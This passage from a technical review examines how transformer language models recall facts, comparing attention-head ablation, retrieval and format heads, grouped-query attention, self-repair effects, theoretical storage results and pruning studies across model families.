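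The controls make this result hard to interpret. In the smaller model, ablating any one of three random early-layer heads changed accuracy by less than five points. In the larger model, ablating two of the random early heads made almost no difference, but ablating the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. Either Mishra happened to pick another rare critical head, or such heads are common in the early layers. Three heads are too few to tell which, and Mishra draws no conclusion from the experiment. A proper test would compare the critical head with 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers and check whether the model still produces an answer in the expected form.

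Mishra also tried to separate specific from general importance more systematically, by subtracting each head's importance for comparable text without reasoning from its importance for reasoning. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking by overall importance, but it changed about as much when Mishra recomputed it on another half of the data, so the difference was no greater than noise. The experiment concerned reasoning, but the same problem could arise with facts. If the heads that matter most for recall also matter most for ordinary text, subtracting one score from the other may leave little to measure reliably.

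### The case that early attention in Qwen recalls facts

Choe and colleagues reach a different conclusion in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, which compares 17 models. They argue that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers, while GPT and Llama models mostly store them in early MLP layers. Two of their tests support this, but a third conflicts with it.

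The first experiment used Meng and colleagues' tracing method at the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, early MLP layers restored much of the probability of the right answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, early attention layers also had a strong effect, which peaked in the fourth layer.

Next they checked whether the recovery depended on attention. They restored the subject's vector as before, but held either attention or the MLP at its noisy values in the layers where the effects had been most concentrated. If the facts come from attention, blocking attention should undo much of the recovery. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared.

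| Model | MLP held at noisy values | Attention held at noisy values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek model based on it | 83.6% | −0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |

Blocking attention made less difference in the two Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, the opposite of what Choe and colleagues' argument predicts. They think the test failed to suppress attention properly, because information can reach the same position by other routes when one is blocked. An MLP layer works on each position separately, so it has no such alternative routes.

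They therefore used a stronger intervention, setting the output of five neighbouring layers to zero at the subject's last token. After this intervention, they measured the share of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens that were similar in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B substantially reduced this share, as did removing early MLP layers in the GPT and Llama models.

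The three results are compatible if early attention combines the parts of a name and MLP layers supply the facts. Suppose the subject is "Michael Jordan". Restoring early attention at "Jordan" brings back clean information about the whole name, which later MLP layers can use to find "basketball". Once the subject's vector contains the whole name, blocking attention at that position has little effect, while blocking the MLP layers prevents the lookup. Zeroing attention from the start keeps information about "Michael" from reaching "Jordan", so the model looks up the wrong name. The Google DeepMind team described the same early step of combining the name in Pythia-2.8B.

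Choe and colleagues' explanation remains possible, because none of their tests compares what goes into an attention layer with what comes out. But the small loss from blocking attention is easier to explain if attention is not the main store of facts. In their more detailed results, Choe and colleagues describe the Qwen family as relying on early attention and MLP layers jointly, which is a weaker claim than their headline. Llama-3.2-3B also lost many related words when they removed early attention, although it should have behaved like the other Llama models, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

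Choe and colleagues' findings also don't explain the collapse that Venkatesh observed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found the strongest attention effect in the fourth layer, while Venkatesh found that only the first layer was critical and that ablations elsewhere improved accuracy. Choe and colleagues intervened only at the subject's last token. Venkatesh disabled attention at every position, including the words of the question, which could cause general damage that the narrower intervention would not. Choe and colleagues did not test unrelated tasks either, so even a large loss of related words could be partly due to general disruption of the model.

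### Heads that retrieve answers from the prompt

The clearest evidence of specialised heads comes from in-context retrieval. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret passphrase is", completed with five random characters, in a long book extract and then asked for the passphrase. No model could have memorised the random characters. Bayram identified the retrieval heads by where their strongest attention fell.

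Bayram masked the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with standard multi-head attention. These were 8.5% of its heads, and masking them lowered its accuracy at finding the passphrase from 100% to 0%. Masking 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 58%, while masking 58 random heads had no effect.

These numbers measure the model's ability to copy something it has just read, so they don't establish that factual recall depends on a small group of heads. They also don't show whether the masked model could still do anything else. Bayram ran a gentler experiment that also tested the models on ordinary text. It zeroed only the 16 of 128 entries best suited to tracking long distances in the 30 strongest retrieval heads. OLMo-2's retrieval accuracy fell to 88.5%, while its perplexity on ordinary text rose by just 0.9%. In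 Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell to 31% and perplexity rose by 10%, so its retrieval heads seem to matter for ordinary text as well.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* provides the most relevant test here because it measures both retrieval and recall of stored facts under the same ablation. In it, Gema and colleagues looked for heads that help a model answer from the meaning of a passage rather than by copying its words. They scored each head by how much it directly raised the right answer's logit when attending to the relevant passage, compared with the rest of the text. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered its retrieval score from 0.401 to zero, while ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

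They then asked questions with no supporting passage. Some asked which country a city belongs to, some came from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known facts, and some were simple sums. Accuracy stayed near its original level. To compare methods of choosing heads, they subtracted the relative loss on these questions from the relative loss on retrieval:

$$\mathrm{DS}(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

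Here $R(k)$ is the retrieval score after $k$ ablations, $P(k)$ is the average accuracy on the other three tasks, and $R_0$ and $P_0$ are the same measures for the intact model. If an ablation reduced the retrieval score to zero and lowered average accuracy on the other tasks from 80% to 76%, the result would be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A head that every task depended on would score close to zero. Their method reached a higher peak than the alternatives in all six models tested, which came from three families.

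Two details limit what this result shows about facts. The average includes arithmetic, so steady arithmetic accuracy could hide part of a drop in factual accuracy. Gema and colleagues also replaced only each head's query, substituting an average one. The query no longer varied with the question, but the head still added to the residual stream. Zeroing the head's whole output might harm recall more.

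Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model can lose most of its ability to use a passage while keeping its stored facts. It also supports the idea that retrieval heads mattered for Ma and colleagues' recall questions because the prompts often contained the answer. Retrieval heads mattered little when Gema and colleagues asked for facts without supplying the answer.

Retrieval heads also seem to be separate from universal heads. *HeadMem* (2026) lists 16 retrieval heads, all in layers 2 to 27, in a Llama model that has 256 KV heads, as Llama-3.1-8B does. The universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are all in layers 0 and 1.

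However, the evidence covers only one direction. If recall had its own heads, ablating them should leave retrieval from the prompt intact. The closest available test is Venkatesh's name-tracking task, which also requires the model to use words from its prompt. The first-layer unit was critical for both factual recall and name tracking.

### Heads that handle the answer format

Bair and colleagues found their two suspected format failures, in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while searching for heads that mattered for WMDP. After they set aside the universal heads, the same one or two heads dominated the results for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ablating just one of them lowered accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU to about 25%, the level of guessing, but the average score on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge barely changed.

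Bair and colleagues suspect that this head handles questions with a list of lettered options, the format WMDP and MMLU share, rather than the knowledge those questions test. The WMDP and MMLU results alone would also fit a head that stores or carries knowledge of nearly every subject, but the models could still answer the school science questions in ARC-Challenge. Bair and colleagues could check their explanation by asking the WMDP and MMLU questions without the options.

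Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made such a comparison in Google's Gemma-3-12B model. They were studying how models grade text and had identified three late heads that took part in both ratings and yes-or-no verdicts. To see whether the heads also mattered for knowledge, they ablated all three and ran several tests, including one on 300 PopQA facts written as unfinished statements without answer options. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

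| Test | Intact model | Three heads ablated | Three random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 79.0 | 63.0 | 80.0 |
| MMLU, abstract algebra | 47.0 | 29.0 | 48.1 |
| MMLU, physics | 52.0 | 38.0 | 51.7 |
| Judging claims true or false (CREAK) | 80.5 | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 65.0 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| Completing a fact (PopQA) | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.8 |

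Removing the heads lowered the model's MMLU score by 14 to 18 points but made no real difference when the model had to supply the fact itself. Scores on the true-or-false and yes-or-no tests also changed little, which suggests that the heads are not needed for judging answers in general. They may help the model choose from a list.

When Feldhus and colleagues also ablated four MLP layers that took part in grading, recall accuracy on PopQA fell to 49.7%, about 13 points below a random control of the same size. In this model, removing the MLP layers caused the loss of stored facts, but most of the drop on MMLU came from removing the heads.

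The result for Qwen2.5-7B was less clear. Ablating the one head that Feldhus and colleagues had identified in this model lowered PopQA accuracy from 44.7% to 38.7% and hardly changed MMLU accuracy. But ablating a random head also lowered PopQA accuracy, to 41.2% on average, so ablating the identified head lowered it by only about 2.5 points more, or seven or eight questions out of 300.

Format-specific heads don't always matter more than random ones either. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) studies heads that answer multiple-choice questions by selecting one of the options and copying it to the output. Removing these heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen reduced accuracy substantially, but in some cases removing random heads reduced it by a similar amount.

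Bair and colleagues also searched the larger Llama-3.1-8B for heads specific to WMDP. They found no head that controlled the multiple-choice format and no small group that controlled the knowledge. Ablating the five heads their method ranked highest for biology lowered the score from 72.5% to 72.0%. The corresponding losses were 3.2 points in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. By comparison, ablating the top five mathematics heads lowered the GSM8K score by 48.4 points. If a few heads carried most of the model's biology knowledge and had no substitutes, the search should have found them. It could easily have missed heads that can substitute for one another, as those in the later stages of recall seem to do in other models.

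## Why recall concentrates in some models and spreads in others

Venkatesh attributes the contrast between Pythia and Qwen2.5 to grouped-query attention (GQA). In each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12 query heads can attend to 12 different positions, but each position has only two value vectors, compared with 12 under standard multi-head attention (MHA). If the values of one KV head stop carrying the subject's identity, the six query heads that share it all lose that information, and none can recover it by attending to other positions.

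Sharing could make recall look concentrated because one ablation removes more of the model, even if the model organises recall in the same way. Sharing could also change how the model learns to organise recall. With only two sets of values per layer, training might put something that every later layer needs, such as the joined pieces of a name, into one of them.

Venkatesh's two other tasks, name tracking (indirect object identification) and continuing a repeated random sequence, allow a rough check. The table gives the number of ablations needed for an 80% loss, converted to query heads. Some of the Qwen figures are upper limits, because several ablations may have hit the same KV head.

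| Task | Model | Ablations | Query heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name tracking | Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 0.5% |
| Name tracking | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1.8% |
| Name tracking | Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 0.3% |
| Name tracking | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.9% |
| Repeated sequence | Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 5.7% |
| Repeated sequence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | up to 10.7% |
| Repeated sequence | Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 2.7% |
| Repeated sequence | Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | up to 5.4% |

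Counted this way, name tracking is more concentrated in Pythia, and the comparison on repeated sequences is inconclusive. The apparent effect of GQA on these tasks may come entirely from the counting method.

In tests of factual recall, Pythia-1.4B lost no more than 30% of its accuracy when all the attention in any one layer was switched off, measured on facts that all three Pythia models knew. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nearly all of its accuracy without its first layer's attention. The Pythia facts were easier, but the number of heads removed can't explain the gap, since the Pythia test removed 16 at a time.

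The same comparison also weakens the case for GQA as an explanation. Removing a whole layer's attention removes all its keys and values, whether or not the heads share them. Sharing can explain how one ablation disables half of a layer, but not why the model needs that half. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have seven query heads per KV head, but the 0.5B model lost far less of its accuracy without its first layer's attention. GQA is therefore not enough to create a first-layer bottleneck, though it might contribute to one.

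### The experiment that would isolate shared keys and values

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and these differences could affect how concentrated recall is. For example, a tokenizer that splits names into more pieces gives attention heads more to join.

The models also differ in how they arrange their layers. As Rushing and Nanda note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel. Both read the same input, so the first MLP layer can't use the first attention layer's output and receives nothing from other tokens. In Qwen2.5, each MLP layer reads the output of the attention before it, so the first MLP layer can come to depend on the first attention layer. This dependence might produce a first-layer bottleneck even without any sharing.

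In a matched experiment, researchers would train models that differ only in their number of KV heads, keeping the layers, query heads, tokenizer, data and data order the same. With 12 query heads per layer, they could compare 12, 6, 2 and 1 KV heads, training each version from several random starting points to measure how much results vary by chance. Sharing KV heads also reduces the number of parameters, so one further version should have wider MLP layers to make up the difference. Researchers would need to test at least two model sizes, because Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B behave so differently.

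The researchers would then test every model on the same facts and prompts, removing the same number of query heads from each. They could compare removing six query heads that share a KV head in the GQA model with removing every possible set of six heads in the corresponding layer of the MHA model. If the largest drops in recall were similar, GQA would only cause six heads to be counted as one. If recall dropped much more in the GQA model, sharing KV heads would have changed how the model organises recall.

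Converting an existing MHA model, as Ainslie and colleagues did with T5, would take less compute than training from scratch. But a converted model might keep the organisation it had learned with separate keys and values, so finding no difference would prove little.

### How later layers compensate for a loss

Recall can also look more spread out than it is, because a model may compensate for an ablation while it is still processing the prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

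They first ran the intact model and calculated how much each layer directly added to the score of its preferred answer. Next, they applied resampling ablation to one attention layer at the last position, using 15 alternative prompts to average out the noise. They then recalculated the direct contributions of all later components. If $\mathrm{DE}_m$ is the contribution of component $m$ in the intact model and $\widetilde{\mathrm{DE}}_m$ its contribution after the ablation, the total compensation is

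$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{m\ \text{after the ablated layer}} \left(\widetilde{\mathrm{DE}}_m - \mathrm{DE}_m\right)$$

In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also compensated. Many of them lowered the score of the leading answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less when attention promoted that answer less.

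In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention accounted for more of the compensation after ablations in early layers, while MLP layers provided almost all of it at layer 23 of 32. At that layer, the size of the original contribution explained 92% of the variation in compensation, which measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost score it restored.

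Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to the score of "baseball", and later layers restore 0.7 when that layer is removed. The final score falls by only 0.3, less than a third of what the layer contributed. If "baseball" led the next answer by 0.5, the model's answer won't change. A search that tests heads one at a time can therefore rank important late heads too low. This self-repair also raises heads-to-80%, because the search has to remove the substitutes as well.

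The earliest layers were an exception. They added almost nothing directly to the answer, but ablating them did great damage, and the compensation had little relation to what they had added. This fits the first-layer collapse in Qwen2.5, since a later layer can promote "baseball" more strongly only if it still has enough information to identify the player. However, McGrath and colleagues measured compensation only in the answer's score, so they could not tell whether later layers also replaced other information the ablated layer would have supplied.

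It is unclear why models learn to compensate for losing components, since this doesn't happen in normal use. One earlier suggestion was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour models that can compensate.

### Backup heads and incomplete repair

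Experiments on single heads show how other heads can compensate when some are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines name tracking in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Two later heads, L10H7 and L11H10, normally suppress a name the model is already about to predict. Without the name movers, they attend to the name less and suppress it less. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair, meaning the model's compensation for the missing heads.

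Backup heads raise the score of any name they attend to, but they attend to it less while the name movers are active. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more, which raises its score. A backup head could therefore have little effect in the intact model but become essential after other heads are ablated. This task doesn't involve stored facts, so it shows how backup can work but not that factual recall uses the same heads.

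Rushing and Nanda later measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They compared the change in the right token's score with the change in the head's own direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several model families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases later components more than made up for the missing head, and the model's prediction improved.

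Even heads in Pythia-1B's last layer showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The cause is the final normalisation, whose divisor $\sigma$ depends on the length of the residual vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $\sigma'$ is smaller and the remaining scores grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

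Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. But it protects the answer less than that figure suggests, because normalisation also enlarges the scores of wrong answers. Suppose the right answer scores 15, its closest rival scores 14, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Removing a head that adds 0.5 to the right answer lowers its score by only 0.21, to 14.79. But the rival rises to 14.28, so the lead falls from 1.0 to 0.51. Judging by the right answer's score alone, an experimenter would conclude that the model had repaired more than half the damage, although it had recovered only 0.01 of the 0.5 lost from the lead.

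How often the divisor shrinks also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens it helped most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output on another text, and in every case when they replaced it with zero. Zeroing a head can even raise the right token's score when the head had supported that token. Venkatesh also used zero ablation but measured recall by accuracy, which depends on which token scores highest, and rescaling all the scores does little to change that.

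Self-repair helps explain why late heads often seem dispensable, but researchers don't know whether it explains the difference between model families. The study by Rushing and Nanda predates Qwen2.5, so it couldn't include that family. Researchers could test this by ablating the same proportion of heads in each model twice, once with later components free to respond and once with their outputs held at the values from the intact run. A larger gap between the two losses in Pythia than in Qwen2.5 would suggest that self-repair contributes to Pythia's higher counts.

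### Facts can fit in attention or in MLP layers

Theory offers another reason for variation, which is that the same facts can fit into a transformer in several ways. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a single matrix. Each input $x$ has a random vector $e_x$ of length one, and each output $y$ has a random vector $u_y$. To store a set of pairs in which input $x$ goes with output $f(x)$, they add up one small matrix per pair:

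$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^\top$$

Multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ gives the right output vector plus interference from the other pairs. The interference is small because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. Apart from logarithmic factors, a matrix with $d^2$ entries can store about $d^2$ pairs. If the input vectors had to be exactly perpendicular, the matrix could store only $d$ pairs.

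They then prove a similar result for a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts. The transformer can recall all of them if it has roughly $SR$ parameters in either the attention layer or the MLP layer, as long as it also has enough attention capacity to pick out the subject and relation from irrelevant words. No model could recall all the facts with far fewer parameters. The proof assumes that different relations never share an answer.

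If the facts are stored in the attention weights, each head handles its own group of subjects and relations. For a subject, the head promotes every answer associated with that subject, and for a relation it promotes every answer of the right kind. Only the correct answer receives both contributions. This resembles the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B. If the facts are stored in the MLP, the heads only bring the subject and relation together, and the MLP looks up the answer for that pair.

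When Nichani and colleagues trained small models on 1,024 invented facts, they could shrink the MLP and enlarge the attention layer, or do the reverse, and keep accuracy near 100%. Their proof also gives no reason to expect few heads rather than many, because its limit on attention applies to the number of heads multiplied by the size of each. A few large heads can therefore replace many small ones.

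How the subjects are divided among heads would greatly affect the result of an ablation test. Suppose ten heads each handled a tenth of the subjects, and other heads handled the relations. Removing one of the ten would destroy a tenth of the facts, so losing 80% would take eight removals. If one large head handled all the subjects, removing it would be enough.

Researchers can test where a small transformer stores its facts by replacing its MLP. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer trained around a frozen MLP that contains a set of facts. After training, the experimenters swap in an MLP with different facts. If the transformer gives the new answers, it was using the MLP; if not, it may have memorised the old ones in its attention weights. To make transformers rely on the MLP, the experimenters imposed several restrictions, including removing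 the residual connections and fixing the value and output matrices so that attention could not transform the information it carried. Ordinary language models don't have these restrictions, so their attention weights may store facts even when the MLP is large.

### One head per relation or two heads per layer

Two constructions published by Ravfogel and colleagues in 2026 show even more directly that recall of the same facts can be concentrated to different degrees. In both, a subject's embedding stores the answer for each relation in a separate block. The embedding for France might have one block for its capital and another for its language, and attention only has to select the right block.

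The first construction uses one layer with one head per relation. For a prompt about the capital of France, the "capital" head attends to France and copies out the capital block. Every other head attends to the relation word, where its own block is empty, so it adds nothing. With 16 relations the model needs 16 heads, and removing one head destroys recall for only one relation.

The second construction uses only two heads per layer but needs $1 + \log_2 R$ layers for $R$ relations, so 16 relations take five layers and ten heads. The first layer copies all 16 blocks to the position of the relation word. Each later layer uses one binary digit of the relation's number to halve the number of candidate blocks, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. One of its two heads erases the blocks that don't match that digit, while the other attends to a start marker and adds nothing.

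Removing the first layer's attention from this model destroys recall for all 16 relations, because the later layers have nothing to select from. Removing one head from a later layer affects the eight relations for which that head does the erasing, leaving two answers about the right subject and no way to choose between them. This design has a first-layer bottleneck like Qwen2.5's, although it has no shared keys and values and stores the same facts as the first design.

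These proofs show what a transformer can do with suitable weights, but they don't show which weights training will find. In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single head whose attention was fixed and uniform, so those experiments could not show whether training tends to produce many specialised heads or a few general ones.

The experiments show that where a model stores facts depends on which weights training can change. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings recalled every fact once the embedding vectors had 128 entries. Models with frozen random embeddings needed 512 entries, because they had to store the facts in their other weights.

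The evidence from large models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a subject's attributes from its vector in five language models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probes usually worked best in the second half of the network. They could therefore read the answers before the model had finished processing, but the model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read.

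### How head roles change during training

Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified one-head model can learn the relation before the subject. At an intermediate stage of training, the model would answer a question about France's capital with the capital of a random country. Something similar happens with people's names in OLMo-7B, an open model with published training snapshots. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that the right name was often among the model's ten most likely answers well before it ranked first.

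Hakimi and colleagues also traced which attention heads contributed to the model's predictions on 160 facts. They compared 40 snapshots with the finished model and sorted the heads by the kind of prediction each contributed to. General heads contributed across whole sentences, relation heads mainly to the answers for a particular relation, and answer-specific heads mainly to the answers for individual facts.

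| Type of head | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 (11%) | 423 (41%) |

General heads made up 83% of the active heads at first and only 55% later. As training went on, recall involved more heads, and more of them had narrow roles. But the model may not need every head that contributes. Hakimi and colleagues didn't ablate any heads, so OLMo-7B might still have a single bottleneck among the 423. Also, a head could count as answer-specific if it contributed to the answer for just one of the 160 facts.

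Heads with narrow roles were the most likely to change them. Between one snapshot and the next, a general head kept its role 95% of the time and an answer-specific head only 48% of the time. The answer-specific heads in the last snapshot before the finished model had an overlap of just 0.2 with the final set, where 1 would mean identical sets. But that snapshot came 838 billion tokens into a 2.7-trillion-token run, so the heads had most of training left to change. MLP layers appeared steadier, although Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer as a single unit, which would hide changes inside it.

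These results suggest that two models with the same architecture could have different ablation counts if one had been trained longer. Repeating Venkatesh's test on the OLMo-7B snapshots would show whether recall becomes harder to break as more heads contribute to it.

### Memorised text and model size

The best evidence on model size comes from verbatim memorisation, which may not use the same heads as factual recall. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) gave models 32 tokens from their training data and kept the passages where the models reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then replaced one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and checked how the output changed. For each type of text, such as code or legal documents, they listed the most important 20% of heads.

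In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, 1.37% of heads were on the list for every type of text. The table gives this share for three families, along with the average overlap between the lists for two types of text. Random lists would overlap by about 11%.

| Model | On every list | Overlap between two types |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.56% | 46.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.10% | 17.0% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.00% | 15.0% |
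| OLMo 2 7B | 0.29% | 22.0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.38% | 18.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3.12% | 20.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.29% | 22.5% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1.37% | 22.5% |

Recall does not consistently become more concentrated as models get larger. The share of common heads falls to zero in Pythia but rises in the largest OLMo models. These shares are hard to compare because the number of text types also varies. The figures for OLMo 2 32B imply only three types, and three random lists would have 0.8% of heads in common. The figures for OLMo 3 32B imply at least five types, for which chance would give at most 0.03%. Its share of 1.37% is therefore more striking than OLMo 2 32B's, even though it is lower.

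Some heads must rank in the top 20% even if no ablation does much harm, so a head in that group may not be indispensable. Chen and colleagues also describe a higher score as a sign of greater importance, but their formula counts the tokens that stay the same after an ablation. This is probably a mistake in the formula, because otherwise their lists would contain the least important heads.

A model's family mattered more consistently than its size. Importance was distributed across layers in much the same way in Pythia models of different sizes, with an average similarity close to 0.9. Successive generations of OLMo also resembled one another, but similarity between families was lower. Pythia and OLMo 2 7B both use standard multi-head attention, so shared keys and values can't explain the difference between them. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to each family's training recipe,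 which for them includes model design and data. The most important heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5 might therefore have been in different layers even if both had used the same kind of attention.

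## What pruning does to factual recall

Pruning makes a model smaller or faster by permanently removing weights, neurons or whole attention heads. The first studies of head pruning, from 2019, found signs that models had many heads they could do without and a few they depended on.

Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the encoder of an English-to-French translation model. The encoder is the part that reads the source sentence. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only eight of the encoder's 96 heads, and four of those removals improved the translations. They then removed heads from the whole model, starting with the least important, and could remove 20% without noticeable harm. In BERT, an early language model tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, they could remove 40%. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more than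 that from either model.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian translation model. This lowered its BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, by only 0.15 points. The last heads removed were specialised and often had a recognisable linguistic role.

When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in one layer at a time, translation quality fell little for most layers. But in the last layer that links the translation to the source sentence, this lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points from 36.05. A translation model also has the sentence it needs in its input, so neither study shows how many heads a model can lose and still recall stored facts.

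### Why an average hides a critical head

Suppose a model has 336 heads, and removing one particular head lowers accuracy on facts by 60 points while removing any other has no effect. The average loss is 0.18 points per head, which makes heads look unimportant even though recall fails without one of them. Pruning the least important heads first also hides the effect of that one head, because it is removed last.

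Random pruning is risky if recall needs several particular heads, but fairly safe if those heads can replace one another. Suppose recall uses five heads, and each independently has a 30% chance of being removed. If all five are necessary, recall survives with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. If any one is enough, recall fails only when all five are removed, so it survives with probability $1 - 0.3^5 \approx 0.998$.

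| Share of heads removed at random | All five necessary heads remain | At least one of five interchangeable heads remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 99.999% |
| 30% | 17% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 0.2% | 83% |

It also matters whether pruning removes KV heads or query heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, recall collapsed when Venkatesh disabled a first-layer KV head that serves six query heads. Randomly pruning 30% of the model's KV heads would remove that head 30% of the time. Randomly pruning 30% of the query heads would remove all six less than 0.1% of the time, but would leave all six intact only 12% of the time. Nobody has reported how many of the six the model needs for recall.

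A head that is redundant at first can also become necessary as pruning removes similar heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a small theoretical model in which each head can learn to detect one of several hidden features. With $H$ heads and $F$ features, pruning can remove about $H - F$ heads without much loss, leaving one head per feature. Suppose there are 12 heads and four features, with three heads for each. Careful pruning could remove eight heads, but removing a ninth would lose a feature. Performance in real models might drop sharply for the same reason, once the spare heads are gone and every further removal does damage.

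### Recall fails before the ability to use a prompt

The best evidence on how pruning affects factual recall comes from studies that prune individual weights rather than heads. Jin and colleagues mostly used SparseGPT, a method that sets some weights to zero one layer at a time and adjusts some of the remaining ones to keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original. They measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

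When the prompt contained no supporting evidence, the pruning limit was 30% of the weights on one set of questions and 40% on another. With evidence in the prompt, the limits rose to 50% and 60%. When the evidence supported a made-up answer and the models had to give that answer, Jin and colleagues could remove 70%. The models could still learn simple classification rules from examples in the prompt after losing 60% to 70% of their weights.

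They repeated parts of the experiment with other methods and models. One of the methods, Wanda, gives each weight the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ measures the size of the inputs that the weight multiplies. It removes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the rest unchanged. Another method, LLM-Pruner, removes connected groups of weights, such as whole heads and neurons. The table gives the most they could prune within the 5% limit, using trivia questions and the simplest classification task.

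| Method and models | Trivia without evidence | Trivia with evidence | Learning a rule from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, OPT and LLaMA (13 to 33 billion parameters) | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Wanda, same models | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| SparseGPT, Pythia-12B | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| LLM-Pruner, LLaMA-7B and 13B | 0% | 5% | 20% |

Recall failed first in every row. For LLM-Pruner, 0% means that even the smallest amount tested, 5% of the layers it was allowed to prune, reduced accuracy too much. LLM-Pruner did not prune the first four or last two layers, so damage to a critical head in the first layer can't explain the loss.

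One explanation, suggested by Jin and colleagues, is that a model needs more parameters for every independent fact it stores, while a small set of parameters might be enough to learn many kinds of rule from examples. This agrees with the proof by Nichani and colleagues that no model can recall a set of unrelated facts with far fewer parameters than facts. The explanation would also apply to models that were small from the start, and Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in them. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter OPT model with the 13-billion one lowered accuracy by more than 5% on questions without evidence. On questions with evidence, a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within that limit.

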